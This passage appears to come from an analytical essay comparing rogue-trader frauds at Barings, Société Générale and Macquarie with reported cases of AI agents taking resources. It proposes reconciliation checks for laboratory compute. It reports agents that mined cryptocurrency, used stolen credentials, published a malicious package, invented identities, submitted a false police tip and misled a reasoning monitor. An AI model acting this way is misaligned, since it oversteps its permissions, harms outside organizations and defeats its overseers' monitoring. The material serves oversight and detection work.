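Increasing the average detection time from one week to one month less than triples the expected size, but increasing it from one month to two makes the expected size unbounded. The expected size is bounded only if the average detection time is below 1/g, which here is 1.44 months, or about 44 days. At any growth rate, this threshold equals 1.44 doubling times.

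A typical holding can stay small even when the average size is unbounded. With an average detection time of two months, half of all holdings are detected before they reach 2.6 times their starting size. The average is unbounded because a few holdings go undetected for so long that they outgrow all the others combined. In practice, something eventually stops their growth, such as a lack of money. If no holding could exceed 1,000 times its starting size, the average would be about 22 times the starting size. An organization could therefore catch most cases early, conclude that its checks work well, and still face nearly all of its potential loss from the few it missed.

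The model's weakest assumption is the constant detection rate. A large position may attract more attention than a small one, which would raise h over time. But people who hide positions also learn which checks to avoid, as Klein did at Macquarie, which would lower h. Growth is rarely steady either, as the figures from Barings show.

In all six bank cases the concealment lasted at least three and a half months, well beyond 44 days. These cases may not be typical, because a position found in its first week seldom leads to a public inquiry. At Barings, a short delay greatly increased the loss. According to the Singapore inspectors' report, if the bank had stopped Leeson at the end of January 1995, it would have lost about a quarter of the final figure and could probably have survived.

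### The cash Barings sent to Singapore

Leeson could make his losses disappear from the accounts, but he still had to pay margin to SIMEX.

Leeson did find a way to reduce the deposits, because SIMEX calculated them partly from figures that his own office reported. Brown and Steenbeek reproduce an example from the Singapore inspectors in which a client had sold 30,000 contracts and account 88888 had bought 27,000. SIMEX charged margin on the gross total, 57,000 contracts. If Leeson's staff recorded a fictitious sale of 26,000 in account 88888, the office reported purchases of only 1,000. SIMEX knew that the office had sold 3,000 more contracts than it had bought, so it calculated 1,000 bought and 4,000 sold, and charged margin on 5,000. The false entry, which the staff reversed the next morning, cut the deposit by 91 percent.

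Even so, the need for money kept rising. Exchange officials said Barings in London transferred $921 million to Singapore for margin calls between the beginning of January and February 24, 1995, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. By the time of the collapse, total funding had reached £742 million, about twice the capital of the whole group, according to The Independent.

Leeson gave London two explanations. He said that arbitrage required large deposits on two exchanges at once, which was true, and that SIMEX demanded "advance" margin during the trading day, before clients in other time zones could pay.

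The first explanation could account for large deposits but not for a continuing outflow of cash. Suppose Barings had bought 10,000 contracts in Singapore and sold the equivalent in Osaka. If the index fell 100 points, Barings would pay 500 million yen in Singapore and receive about the same amount in Osaka. A matched position ties up cash, but its daily gains and losses roughly cancel. If an office needs more and more money as the market falls, it probably holds a bet in one direction.

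Nobody in London made that comparison. Head office sent the money without checking the requests independently or matching them to any known trading position, according to the statement in Hansard. Managers generally believed they were lending to clients who wanted to trade, but nobody asked why Barings had apparently lent more than £300 million for this purpose while holding only about £31 million of the clients' collateral.

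There were signs of trouble with the cash much earlier. The Independent reported that a High Court judge later held that the auditors, Deloitte, should have investigated an imbalance in the Singapore office's deposits with SIMEX in December 1993, 14 months before the collapse. The newspaper also reported that SIMEX asked about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin payments on account 88888 on January 5, 1995.

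### Cash-flow anomalies at Société Générale

Société Générale was a much larger bank, and its ordinary payments were large enough to hide Kerviel's. Its inspectors examined whether deposits, daily margin calls or the traders' cash balances could have revealed the fraud.

The deposits were the clearest signal. From April 2007, Kerviel's operating centre accounted on average for a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division owed to the Frankfurt office of Fimat, the group's brokerage subsidiary. Its share reached 60 percent in early November. When the bank ran short of bonds for these deposits, it added cash. It made one cash payment of more than EUR 500 million in 2007, and five between January 1 and 18, 2008.

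Fimat sent a daily statement that broke the deposits down by account, and one of those accounts served only Kerviel's centre. The team that received the statement had to cover the total, but it never analyzed the breakdown and did not know whose account that was. A monthly spreadsheet also showed what each centre's deposits cost, but it went only to a manager five levels above Kerviel.

The daily margin calls were far less informative. The bank made one combined payment to Fimat for all its trading, so gains and losses elsewhere obscured Kerviel's share, and someone who watched only the total would have had almost no chance of noticing him. Even in hindsight, the inspectors could find no direct correlation between these payments and his positions for the period before mid-January 2008.

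The third indicator was each operating centre's cash balance, which traders and their managers received every morning. Kerviel's centre needed EUR 1 billion on average between early June and late July 2007, while a centre trading similar products in Germany had an average negative balance of EUR 110 million that year. From December 28 to January 1, Kerviel's centre had an excess of EUR 1.3 billion, because the profit from his closed index positions had arrived in cash. His false trades could cancel that profit in the results, but the money remained in the bank.

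In July 2007 a treasurer told the manager above Kerviel's direct supervisor that the centre had taken two loans of EUR 500 million each. The manager asked Kerviel only whether he needed to renew them. Kerviel replied that he did not, because a client had repaid a product.

Société Générale's inspectors acknowledged that the balances were hard to interpret. The balances were projections that changed when traders amended or cancelled trades, and they combined many kinds of payment. Borrowing EUR 500 million raised a trader's balance by that amount, and buying EUR 200 million of shares lowered it by that amount, although he had made no profit or loss in either case.

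### What an AI agent's holdings consume

The closest equivalent of margin for an AI agent is the electricity and chip time needed to run something. A job uses electricity and takes chip time away from other jobs, however it is described. If each chip needs 1 kilowatt including cooling, a job that runs on 512 chips for ten hours uses 5,120 kilowatt-hours, and an agent cannot reduce that by editing a log. Other resources need much less electricity and chip time, and some need almost none.

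| Holding | What it consumes while the agent keeps it | Where the cost appears |
|---|---|---|
| A running job | GPU-hours and electricity | Chip and power telemetry |
| A rented machine left idle | A fee for every hour | The cloud company's bill |
| The laboratory's own chips, reserved but idle | Little power, but other teams cannot use them | Longer queues for chips |
| Money moved to another account | Nothing after the transfer | A lower balance in the first account |
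| A copied file | Storage space | Storage totals, and network traffic during the copying |
| A stored credential | Almost nothing | Sign-in logs, but only once someone uses it |

Files can be very valuable for their size. A trained model's parameters are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a trillion of them take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. Copying them creates a burst of traffic, but afterwards the copy only takes up disk space, which costs little compared with the chips that trained the model.

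Even for running jobs, the comparison with margin is limited, because no outside party demands payment for the chips a laboratory owns. An exchange can close a position if the firm does not pay, and Leeson's trading ended when Barings failed to meet its margin requirements on February 23, 1995. A small job can also go unnoticed in a total, as Kerviel's margin calls did. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, an agent's unauthorized job on 64 of them uses 0.064 percent of capacity, far less than the ordinary variation from hour to hour.

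A rogue trader's hidden position can grow because the trader doubles bets to recover losses, but this gives no general reason to expect an AI agent's holdings to grow. An agent has no trading losses to recover and no career to protect. Something similar might happen if an agent kept failing at a task and launched larger and larger runs to succeed.

Concealment weakens limits on AI agents as it does on traders, because a quota cannot restrain chips that the quota system does not count. The detection model also applies to agents, since it uses only the rate of growth, not the motive behind it. An agent's hidden holding could grow much faster than one in a bank, because a program can start copies of itself or rent more machines without waiting for a market to open. If the holding doubled every day, the laboratory would need to find it within 35 hours on average to keep its expected size bounded.

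An agent's holding may also stay the same size. If g is zero, the formula gives an expected size of X at any detection speed, but the total compute used still increases over time. An agent that continuously holds 64 chips uses about 10,750 GPU-hours in a week and almost 94,000 in two months.

Credentials fit the model worst, because their effect can change suddenly. An agent might keep a copied password to a cloud account for months, with no effect on the laboratory's power readings or cloud bills, and then use it to start several hundred machines within minutes. How much it could obtain would depend on what the account allowed.

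## What AI agents have taken without permission so far

AI laboratories have begun to publish accounts of agents that took things nobody had given them. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 include one agent that diverted computing power, several that used other people's credentials, and one that tried to get money and failed. Most of these agents were being trained or tested. The laboratories wrote most of the accounts and chose what to search for, so nobody can tell from the number of cases how common such behaviour is.

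### Computing power: the ROME case

ROME is an AI model for programming tasks, trained by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, a group affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Its training, described in *Let It Flow* (2025), included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high scores. In a typical task, the agent had to repair a faulty program, and automated tests checked the result. It could run code and use tools inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

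Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins. The team treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, thinking that the rules for outgoing traffic might be wrong or that an outsider might have broken in.

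But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and training logs. The suspicious traffic always coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs of those episodes that the model itself had started the actions that led to the traffic.

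According to the team, the agent used chips assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs and took computing power away from the training. In the case the team found most striking, it also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, and this kind of connection can give an outsider remote access. The agent did both without being prompted to, and neither was needed for its tasks. The team's training metrics showed no sign of a problem. The team found the cause only because it could match its own records against the firewall's separate ones, a check that banks call reconciliation.

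The incident takes up two paragraphs of a long technical paper, which leave out most of what an investigator would want to know. The team gives no dates, number of episodes, or amount of chip time or money, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent took 5 GPU-hours or 50,000. They do not reproduce the logs or mention whether the mining earned any coins or who could have collected them. They first describe traffic "consistent with cryptomining-related activity", then a few sentences later state as fact that the agent used chips for mining, without explaining what made them sure.

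These gaps leave room to doubt the team's interpretation that the behaviour arose spontaneously during reinforcement learning. Malicious software is another possible explanation. Criminals often hide mining programs in software packages that look useful, and an agent that installed one would start mining without being instructed to. The logs would still show that the agent ran the code. The team built ROME's practice tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and later listed malicious files in existing code among the dangers it trained the model to handle. The team's statement that the agent acted "proactively" counts against malicious software as the cause, but nobody else can check this without the commands.

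It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning was the cause. ROME had already trained on large amounts of public code and on tasks drawn from developer forums, including system administration, where remote connections are routine, so it could have learned to open one by imitation. To tell which explanation is right, the team would have to count such episodes before and during reinforcement learning, and they don't report those counts.

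### Staff who mined on research computers

People have also used research computers without permission for the same purpose. In February 2014, the Harvard Crimson reported that someone had mined the cryptocurrency dogecoin on Odyssey, a Harvard research computing cluster. The mining used a significant share of the cluster's resources, and the university barred the person from its research computing facilities. In February 2018, the BBC reported the arrest of engineers at Russia's nuclear research centre in Sarov who had tried to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's supercomputer. The supercomputer was supposed to stay off the internet, and the attempt to connect it alerted the security department.

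At Sarov, as with ROME, the mining was discovered through its network connection, not its use of the chips. A miner normally has to exchange data with an outside network to earn anything, which makes mining easier to detect than most ways of misusing a computer. An agent that used the same chips to run an unauthorized experiment inside the laboratory might have sent nothing through the firewall.

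The human cases also differ from ROME in motive. Staff who mine coins can spend them, but the ROME team mentions no account that the agent could have benefited from. A human culprit is therefore worth ruling out, because someone with access to the training servers could have planted a mining program for the agent to run. The log matching alone would not exclude that.

### Credentials

Agents have taken credentials in many more of the published cases, mostly during cybersecurity tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own records for similar events. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in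 our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret data. According to its instructions, the agent had no internet access. In fact it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, and each time it attacked real organizations.

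The model Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it took credentials for the company's software and infrastructure, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed the package, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

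The search had missed a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password in a file, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings to make the system easier to enter. No security control detected the break-in, and the model stopped only when it had used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could read and write.

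An agent in a security test has instructions to attack something, so these incidents are a poor guide to what agents do in ordinary work. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, come closer to it. Anthropic sorted them into four categories:

- using a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server;
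- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI incidents, describes several tasks in which AI models attacked computer systems although no one had asked them to. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server. Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. While working on a statistics project for one of Anthropic's researchers, it also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and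 used it to query a database without paying the required fee.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic was also still reviewing its internal use of Claude, where an agent would have the best access to its own resources as a company.

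Some evidence on rates comes from system cards, the reports that laboratories publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. That rate could still mean almost 1,000 cases in every 10 million outputs. Anthropic wrote in September that the model had also used low-level access to a machine to search for users' credentials.

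Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. According to a summary by Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, and said that the model had stopped each time.

### Money

None of these disclosures describes an agent that spent money without approval. The closest case is the Mythos 5 incident. The model needed a PyPI account to publish its package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. Anthropic found that the model failed to find a free number, so it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, both without success. It then found a free email provider that did not ask for a phone number, and continued without money.

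The state agency was not paid the fee for its database, but no money left Anthropic's accounts, so a check on Anthropic's spending would have found nothing.

The absence of a completed case is weak evidence that agents don't overspend. Anthropic's largest search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found no further cases as severe as the first four. But an agent that rented too many machines through an account it had permission to use would not have broken into anything, so a review looking for break-ins could easily miss it. To find it, someone would have to compare the bill with what the task required.

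### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Agent and task | What it took | Who noticed | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, programming tasks in training | Chip time | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.6, security test, January 2026 | Passwords and other credentials | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, security tests | Credentials and company data | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
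| Claude Haiku 4.5, example tasks on web pages, July 2026 | Nothing, but it sent a false police tip | Anthropic, in its later reviews | 72 days |

The last case involved no resources, but it is the most precisely dated. On July 18, Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a form for tips. The instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but did not mention forms. The model submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

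Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about it until then. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The department called the delay "unacceptable". If a hidden holding doubles every month, its expected size is no longer bounded once the average detection time reaches 44 days. An average of 72 days would be well past that threshold.

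Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's automatic security system removed the harmful package after about an hour, but nobody connected the package with Anthropic at the time.

The quick detections came from systems that monitored network traffic live. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also discovered an incident this way on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the same test and found that in 10 of them, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations.

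Anthropic had complete transcripts of its incidents for months before anyone read them. Similarly, Société Générale never analyzed the daily statement that showed the deposits for Kerviel's centre.

### Taking without hiding, and hiding without taking

All six rogue traders falsified their employers' records to keep what they had built up. The published accounts describe no AI agent that took a resource and then falsified its laboratory's records. Anthropic concluded that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four security-test incidents. The ROME paper says that mining "quietly" took computing power away from training, but reports no attempt to hide the mining. It lists log manipulation as a danger to train against, without giving an example.

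ROME still comes closest to concealed accumulation, which does not depend on motive. Some of the chips meant for training were mining cryptocurrency while the laboratory presumably still had them on record as training chips, so the record would have been wrong without anyone altering an entry.

An agent can also mislead a check without hiding anything. Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught Mythos 5's attack. The monitor missed it because the reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The team that checked Klein's profits at Macquarie also accepted his explanations, although Klein knew they were false.

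Agents have deceived outsiders more clearly. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it invented online identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer did not accept the code. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but its target was a stranger on the internet, not the people supervising the test.

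Other agents have hidden things from their overseers, but in cases that involved no known theft. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in training and testing, including attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled transcripts in simulations that researchers had designed to bring out such behaviour. The simulations show what a model can do under some conditions, but not how often it happens.

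Current models have therefore taken resources without permission and hidden their actions, as rogue traders do, but no published case shows a model doing both. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that hid its holdings well would not appear in the published record. The bank cases have the same bias, since every trader in them was eventually discovered.

### Side effects of training, or a search for resources

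In the published cases, agents may have taken resources as a side effect of training that rewards them for finishing tasks, or the cases may be early signs of agents that gather resources for later use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others raised the second possibility before these agents existed. They argued that a capable agent with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources, because resources help with so many goals.

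The credential cases fit the side-effect reading well. In its October report, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number, and it stopped looking once it had an email address. The research model scanned thousands of targets only after it failed to reach the one it was supposed to attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after trying and failing to abort its task. It also changed a system's settings, which made re-entry easier. That could have been preparation for later, or equally for the next step of the same run.

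ROME's mining fits less well, because it did nothing for the task. The team calls it an "instrumental side effect", but an instrumental action is a means to an end and a side effect is not. The team has not identified an end that the mining served, and if there was none, it is unclear why training on programming tasks would encourage it.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning offers a partial answer. The team started from a standard method called REINFORCE, which changes the model in the direction

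∇J = E[R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)]

Here τ is one complete attempt at a task, R(τ) is its score, π(τ) is the probability that the model produces that attempt, and E is the average over many attempts. The logarithm of π(τ) is a sum over the steps in the attempt, so every step gets the same weight. Suppose an attempt to repair some code has 40 steps, two of which start a mining program, and the repaired code passes its tests. Training then makes all 40 steps more likely, including the two that contributed nothing to the repair.

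If mining makes no difference to the score, this effect should cancel out over many attempts, because successful attempts without mining lower its probability about as much as successful attempts with it raise it. Chance could still strengthen a habit the model already had, but the formula doesn't explain where the habit came from. The team later developed a method that assigns credit to smaller groups of steps, but it doesn't say which method it was using when the mining occurred.

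A model's written reasoning cannot settle the matter either. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied only on what the model said it believed. When researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that real people would come to harm. They saw similar results in models from other companies. If a model's stated reasons are this unreliable, the lack of a stated plan to gather resources is weak evidence that the model has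 no such plan.

Agents' behaviour is better evidence. So far it favours the view that they take credentials as a side effect of persistence, but it leaves ROME unexplained. No published case shows an agent that kept a resource after its task ended, or took much more than the task could use. If taking is a side effect of persistence, it should be common when an agent cannot finish with what it has, and rare otherwise. An agent that gathered resources for later would also take them during easy tasks, when it needed nothing more. Anthropic has measured the case where an agent cannot finish with what it has. It built a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did such things about 30 percent of the time.

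## Checking internal records against independent ones

The ROME team compared its logs with the firewall's alerts only after the alerts had recurred across several training runs. Banks make this kind of comparison every day, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and it is the control best able to expose a fictitious trade. Yet the frauds at Macquarie, Barings and Société Générale went on for months or years, even though all three banks had access to outside records that contradicted their traders.

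### How a reconciliation works

The checker first chooses two records of the same activity that different parties wrote. A trader's entries and a risk report calculated from them do not qualify, because a false entry appears in both. The trader's entries and the exchange's statement do. The checker then matches them item by item. Suppose they list these trades in one futures contract on the same day:

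| Trade | Bank's system | Exchange's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bought 100 at 7,500 | Bought 100 at 7,500 | Match |
| B | Bought 50 at 7,510 | Bought 50 at 7,501 | Break: prices differ |
| C | Sold 150 at 7,505 | Nothing | Break: no outside trade |
| D | Nothing | Bought 20 at 7,498 | Break: missing from the bank's books |

The bank's system shows the trader holding no contracts (100 + 50 − 150 = 0), but the exchange's statement shows 170 bought. Trade B is probably a typing error. Trade C, which appears only in the bank's system, could be a mistake or a fictitious sale. Trade D, which appears only in the exchange's statement, could be a late entry or a hidden purchase. The checker has to search in both directions, because only looking up the bank's entries in the exchange's statement would reveal C but not D.

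Comparing totals is quicker than comparing individual trades, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If the bank's books omit a purchase of 20 contracts and a sale of 20, the net position still matches the independent record.

Each break then needs an owner other than the trader who made the entry. The owner can ask the trader what happened, but has to verify the answer. For trade C, that means asking the exchange or the broker directly. The break stays open until the outside evidence arrives. If the trader cancels trade C, the two lists agree on that item, but nobody has learned why it was there.

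### Trades and payments that nobody compared

Macquarie's daily check compared the traders' entries with the exchanges' data, but it excluded trades with future clearing dates, and no other control covered those trades. Klein kept most of his fictitious trades out of the check by giving them future clearing dates. The FCA found that the bank had identified the check's design problems before he entered his first fictitious trade. Two outside reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, had raised issues with the bank's controls on unauthorized trading, and its internal auditors reported related problems in February 2020. Macquarie set up a project to fix these problems but gave it few dedicated staff. The FCA thought the bank would probably have caught Klein much earlier if the project had fixed them.

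The flawed check also weakened a second control. Supervisors received a weekly report on cancelled, amended and backdated trades, where Klein's thousands of changes should have stood out. Until May 2021, the report's summary left out futures cleared on an exchange. After that, the system automatically marked them as explained, on the reasoning that the daily check already covered them. A committee approved these rules in November 2020, while it still had unanswered questions about whether the daily check worked.

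At Société Générale, the back office compared the amounts claimed by the clearing broker with those calculated by the bank's accounting system. These could match no matter how large Kerviel's position was, because his futures were genuine. Nearly all the fictitious trades that offset them had a placeholder or an internal counterparty, so there was no outside firm's statement to check them against. Finding them required searching the internal records for trades without an outside counterparty. The Société Générale inspectors found that the bank had no control dedicated to such trades, or to trades that someone had cancelled or changed.

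Barings never finished checking its Singapore office's requests for money against independent records. At the end of each trading day, Leeson or his staff asked London for money in round amounts. London could use a data feed to work out how much of it clients needed for margin, which left a large remainder. According to a confidential report to the bank's administrators, which Gleeson (1995) drew on in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, London seems to have assumed that the remainder paid for positions held by Baring Securities Japan, another company in the group. But outside banks and other parts of the group were already funding those positions. The unreconciled amount grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on February 24, 1995.

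The comparison would not have been difficult. According to the statement in Hansard, the official British report concluded that managers who examined the information behind the funding requests should have discovered that it was meaningless. Singapore's inspectors noted that senior managers found account 88888 within hours of Leeson's disappearance, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. The inspectors thought Barings should have investigated the requests from June 1994 onward.

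### Breaks that went back to the trader

When Macquarie's check did turn up a mismatch, the operations team took it to the trader concerned and decided for itself whether to escalate it. In July 2020 the team noticed that several of Klein's trades had sat in the bank's system for days without a matching exchange entry before he closed them. The team discussed this with a supervisor and the division's operating staff, but nobody established why it had happened. In November 2021 at least one member of the team knew that Klein was giving certain trades future clearing dates, but he continued for three more months.

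In late 1994 Tony Hawes, the treasurer of Baring Securities, insisted that someone still had to reconcile the client loans in Singapore. Barings assigned the task to Simon Jones, a regional operations director, and to Leeson, the trader who had created the difference. Nobody but Leeson seems to have been able to explain the account. The Independent reported that SIMEX complained in a letter on January 11, 1995, that it could not get an adequate explanation of the $100 million margin discrepancy only because Leeson was away.

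Even a genuine outside document is no longer independent evidence if the trader can alter it before passing it on. At Macquarie, a valuation team was supposed to obtain brokers' price quotes independently or test any that traders supplied. Some of its members accepted quotes from Klein without testing them. He falsified 46 of the quotes he provided, or 63 percent, mostly by altering the figures. Sometimes he also changed the date or deleted months of data. Macquarie afterwards reaffirmed that the team must get its prices directly from the brokers.

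### Breaks that staff closed on an explanation

Société Générale's inspectors counted 39 alerts directly linked to Kerviel's fraud. Many came from a monthly exercise in which staff explained the differences between front-office and accounting figures. It produced 13 alerts about his trades between March and October 2007, and the inspectors linked 12 of them to the fraud.

In April 2007 this exercise turned up an unexplained difference of EUR 95 million. Three fictitious DAX futures trades with a placeholder counterparty accounted for EUR 88 million, and a fictitious forward with ClickOptions accounted for most of the rest. Staff exchanged many e-mails about the trades, asked the front office for proof, and raised the matter at an accounts committee meeting. Kerviel's justification involved warrants, a kind of option sold to investors, that had expired early because the index reached a set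 level. In May, staff reported a further difference involving 74,000 DAX futures, which represented about EUR 14 billion of shares. The middle office twice told two of Kerviel's superiors about such anomalies, which he had explained incoherently, but neither superior reacted.

The check against the clearing broker also worked once, in February 2007, when it exposed a trade of Kerviel's that the broker did not have. The back office accepted an e-mail from the middle office promising that the trade would disappear from the books, and treated the discrepancy as resolved. The back office was similarly undemanding when comparisons with ClickOptions showed differences of EUR 1.4 million in June and EUR 36 million in July, both caused by fictitious trades.

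The inspectors concluded that staff had rarely broken the rules. The procedures required them to resolve discrepancies, and a cancellation or a plausible correction was enough to do so. The procedures did not explicitly require anyone to verify what Kerviel said. A laboratory could easily repeat this mistake by measuring its reviewers on how many discrepancies they close.

At Barings, senior managers themselves explained away a discrepancy. Singapore's inspectors accused the group's chief executive, Peter Norris, and its regional manager, James Bax, of playing down the 7.8 billion yen (about £50 million) missing from the Singapore office's balance sheet. Both denied it, but the inspectors did not believe them. On February 13, 1995, 13 days before the bank collapsed, the head of group risk control called the discrepancy an "operational error".

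### Chips: scheduler, telemetry, power and bills

An AI laboratory can account for its computing power by comparing records it mostly already has: the scheduler's log, chip telemetry, cloud bills and readings from the building's power meter.

| Records compared | What a difference could reveal | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and chip telemetry | Chips working without a job | A finished job that left a program running |
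| Chip telemetry and power meter | Altered or missing telemetry | Cooling and other equipment on the same meter |
| List of rented machines and cloud bill | Machines rented through an unlisted account | Charges that arrive days late |

Suppose a laboratory owns 10,000 chips, which gives it 10,000 × 24 = 240,000 GPU-hours a day. One day the scheduler shows 228,000 GPU-hours allocated and 12,000 idle, but telemetry shows chips busy for 231,600. If allocated chips were always busy, the unexplained work would be:

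231,600 − 228,000 = 3,600 GPU-hours

That is equivalent to 150 chips running all day without a job.

In practice, allocated chips often wait for data or stand idle after a crash. If they were busy only 98 percent of the time, they would account for 223,440 GPU-hours, leaving 8,160 unexplained, the equivalent of 340 chips running for a day. This small change in one assumption more than doubles the unexplained work. From the totals, the laboratory can conclude only that the chips listed as idle did between 3,600 and 12,000 GPU-hours of work.

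Matching records chip by chip removes the need for the assumption. If the scheduler lists a chip as idle from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. and telemetry shows it busy throughout, there is a break of nine GPU-hours, whatever the other 9,999 chips were doing. This matching also reveals small holdings. An agent that ran 64 idle chips all day would add only 0.64 percent to the laboratory's total, but it would cause 64 separate breaks.

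The bank cases suggest how to handle these breaks. If an agent reports that it was running a diagnostic, someone else should look for the maintenance request. The break should stay open even if the agent stops the program. The laboratory should also be wary of excluding whole categories from the check. Engineers will want to exclude machines under repair, newly installed chips and short test jobs because they produce tiresome false breaks, but an agent could then use them unobserved.

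Power readings help only if the laboratory knows what its machines normally draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which an AI server drew at most 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent less than the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. Suppose a laboratory has allocated 1,000 such servers, with eight chips each, and expects them to draw the rated 10.2 megawatts. Because they would draw at most 8.4 megawatts, another 214 servers, with about 1,700 chips, could run without permission before the meter reached the expected figure. Power also varies with the settings of a training run, so the laboratory needs measurements from its own jobs.

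For rented machines, the check should start from the cloud bill. The laboratory also needs each provider to list every account under the company's name, because it may never receive the bill for a hidden account.

### When the totals agree

An agent can avoid all of these breaks by running its own work inside an approved job. Suppose it has 512 chips for ten hours to train a model and spends part of the time on something else. The scheduler shows 5,120 GPU-hours allocated, telemetry shows busy chips, and the power reading looks normal. To detect the diversion, the laboratory has to compare the work done with the work it expected.

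One way is to count the job's output. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model processes. Two of the six belong to the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and four to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The expected number of tokens is therefore:

tokens = (chips × seconds × operations per second) / (6 × parameters)

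If each of the 512 GPUs sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the model has 10 billion parameters, ten hours of training should process about 123 billion tokens. If the log shows only 117 billion, about 245 GPU-hours are unexplained.

A shortfall of that size has many possible causes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite measurements in which temperature alone changed training speed by 1 to 2 percent over a day. Overheating chips and congested network links can cut speed by tens of percent for seconds to hours. The training job also writes its own token count, so an agent that controls the job could inflate the count. The laboratory could rerun part of the job from a saved copy and see whether it reaches the same result in the same time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, notes that power readings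 put a much tighter limit on hidden computing once an inspector can rerun the declared work.

### Recognizing work by its power draw

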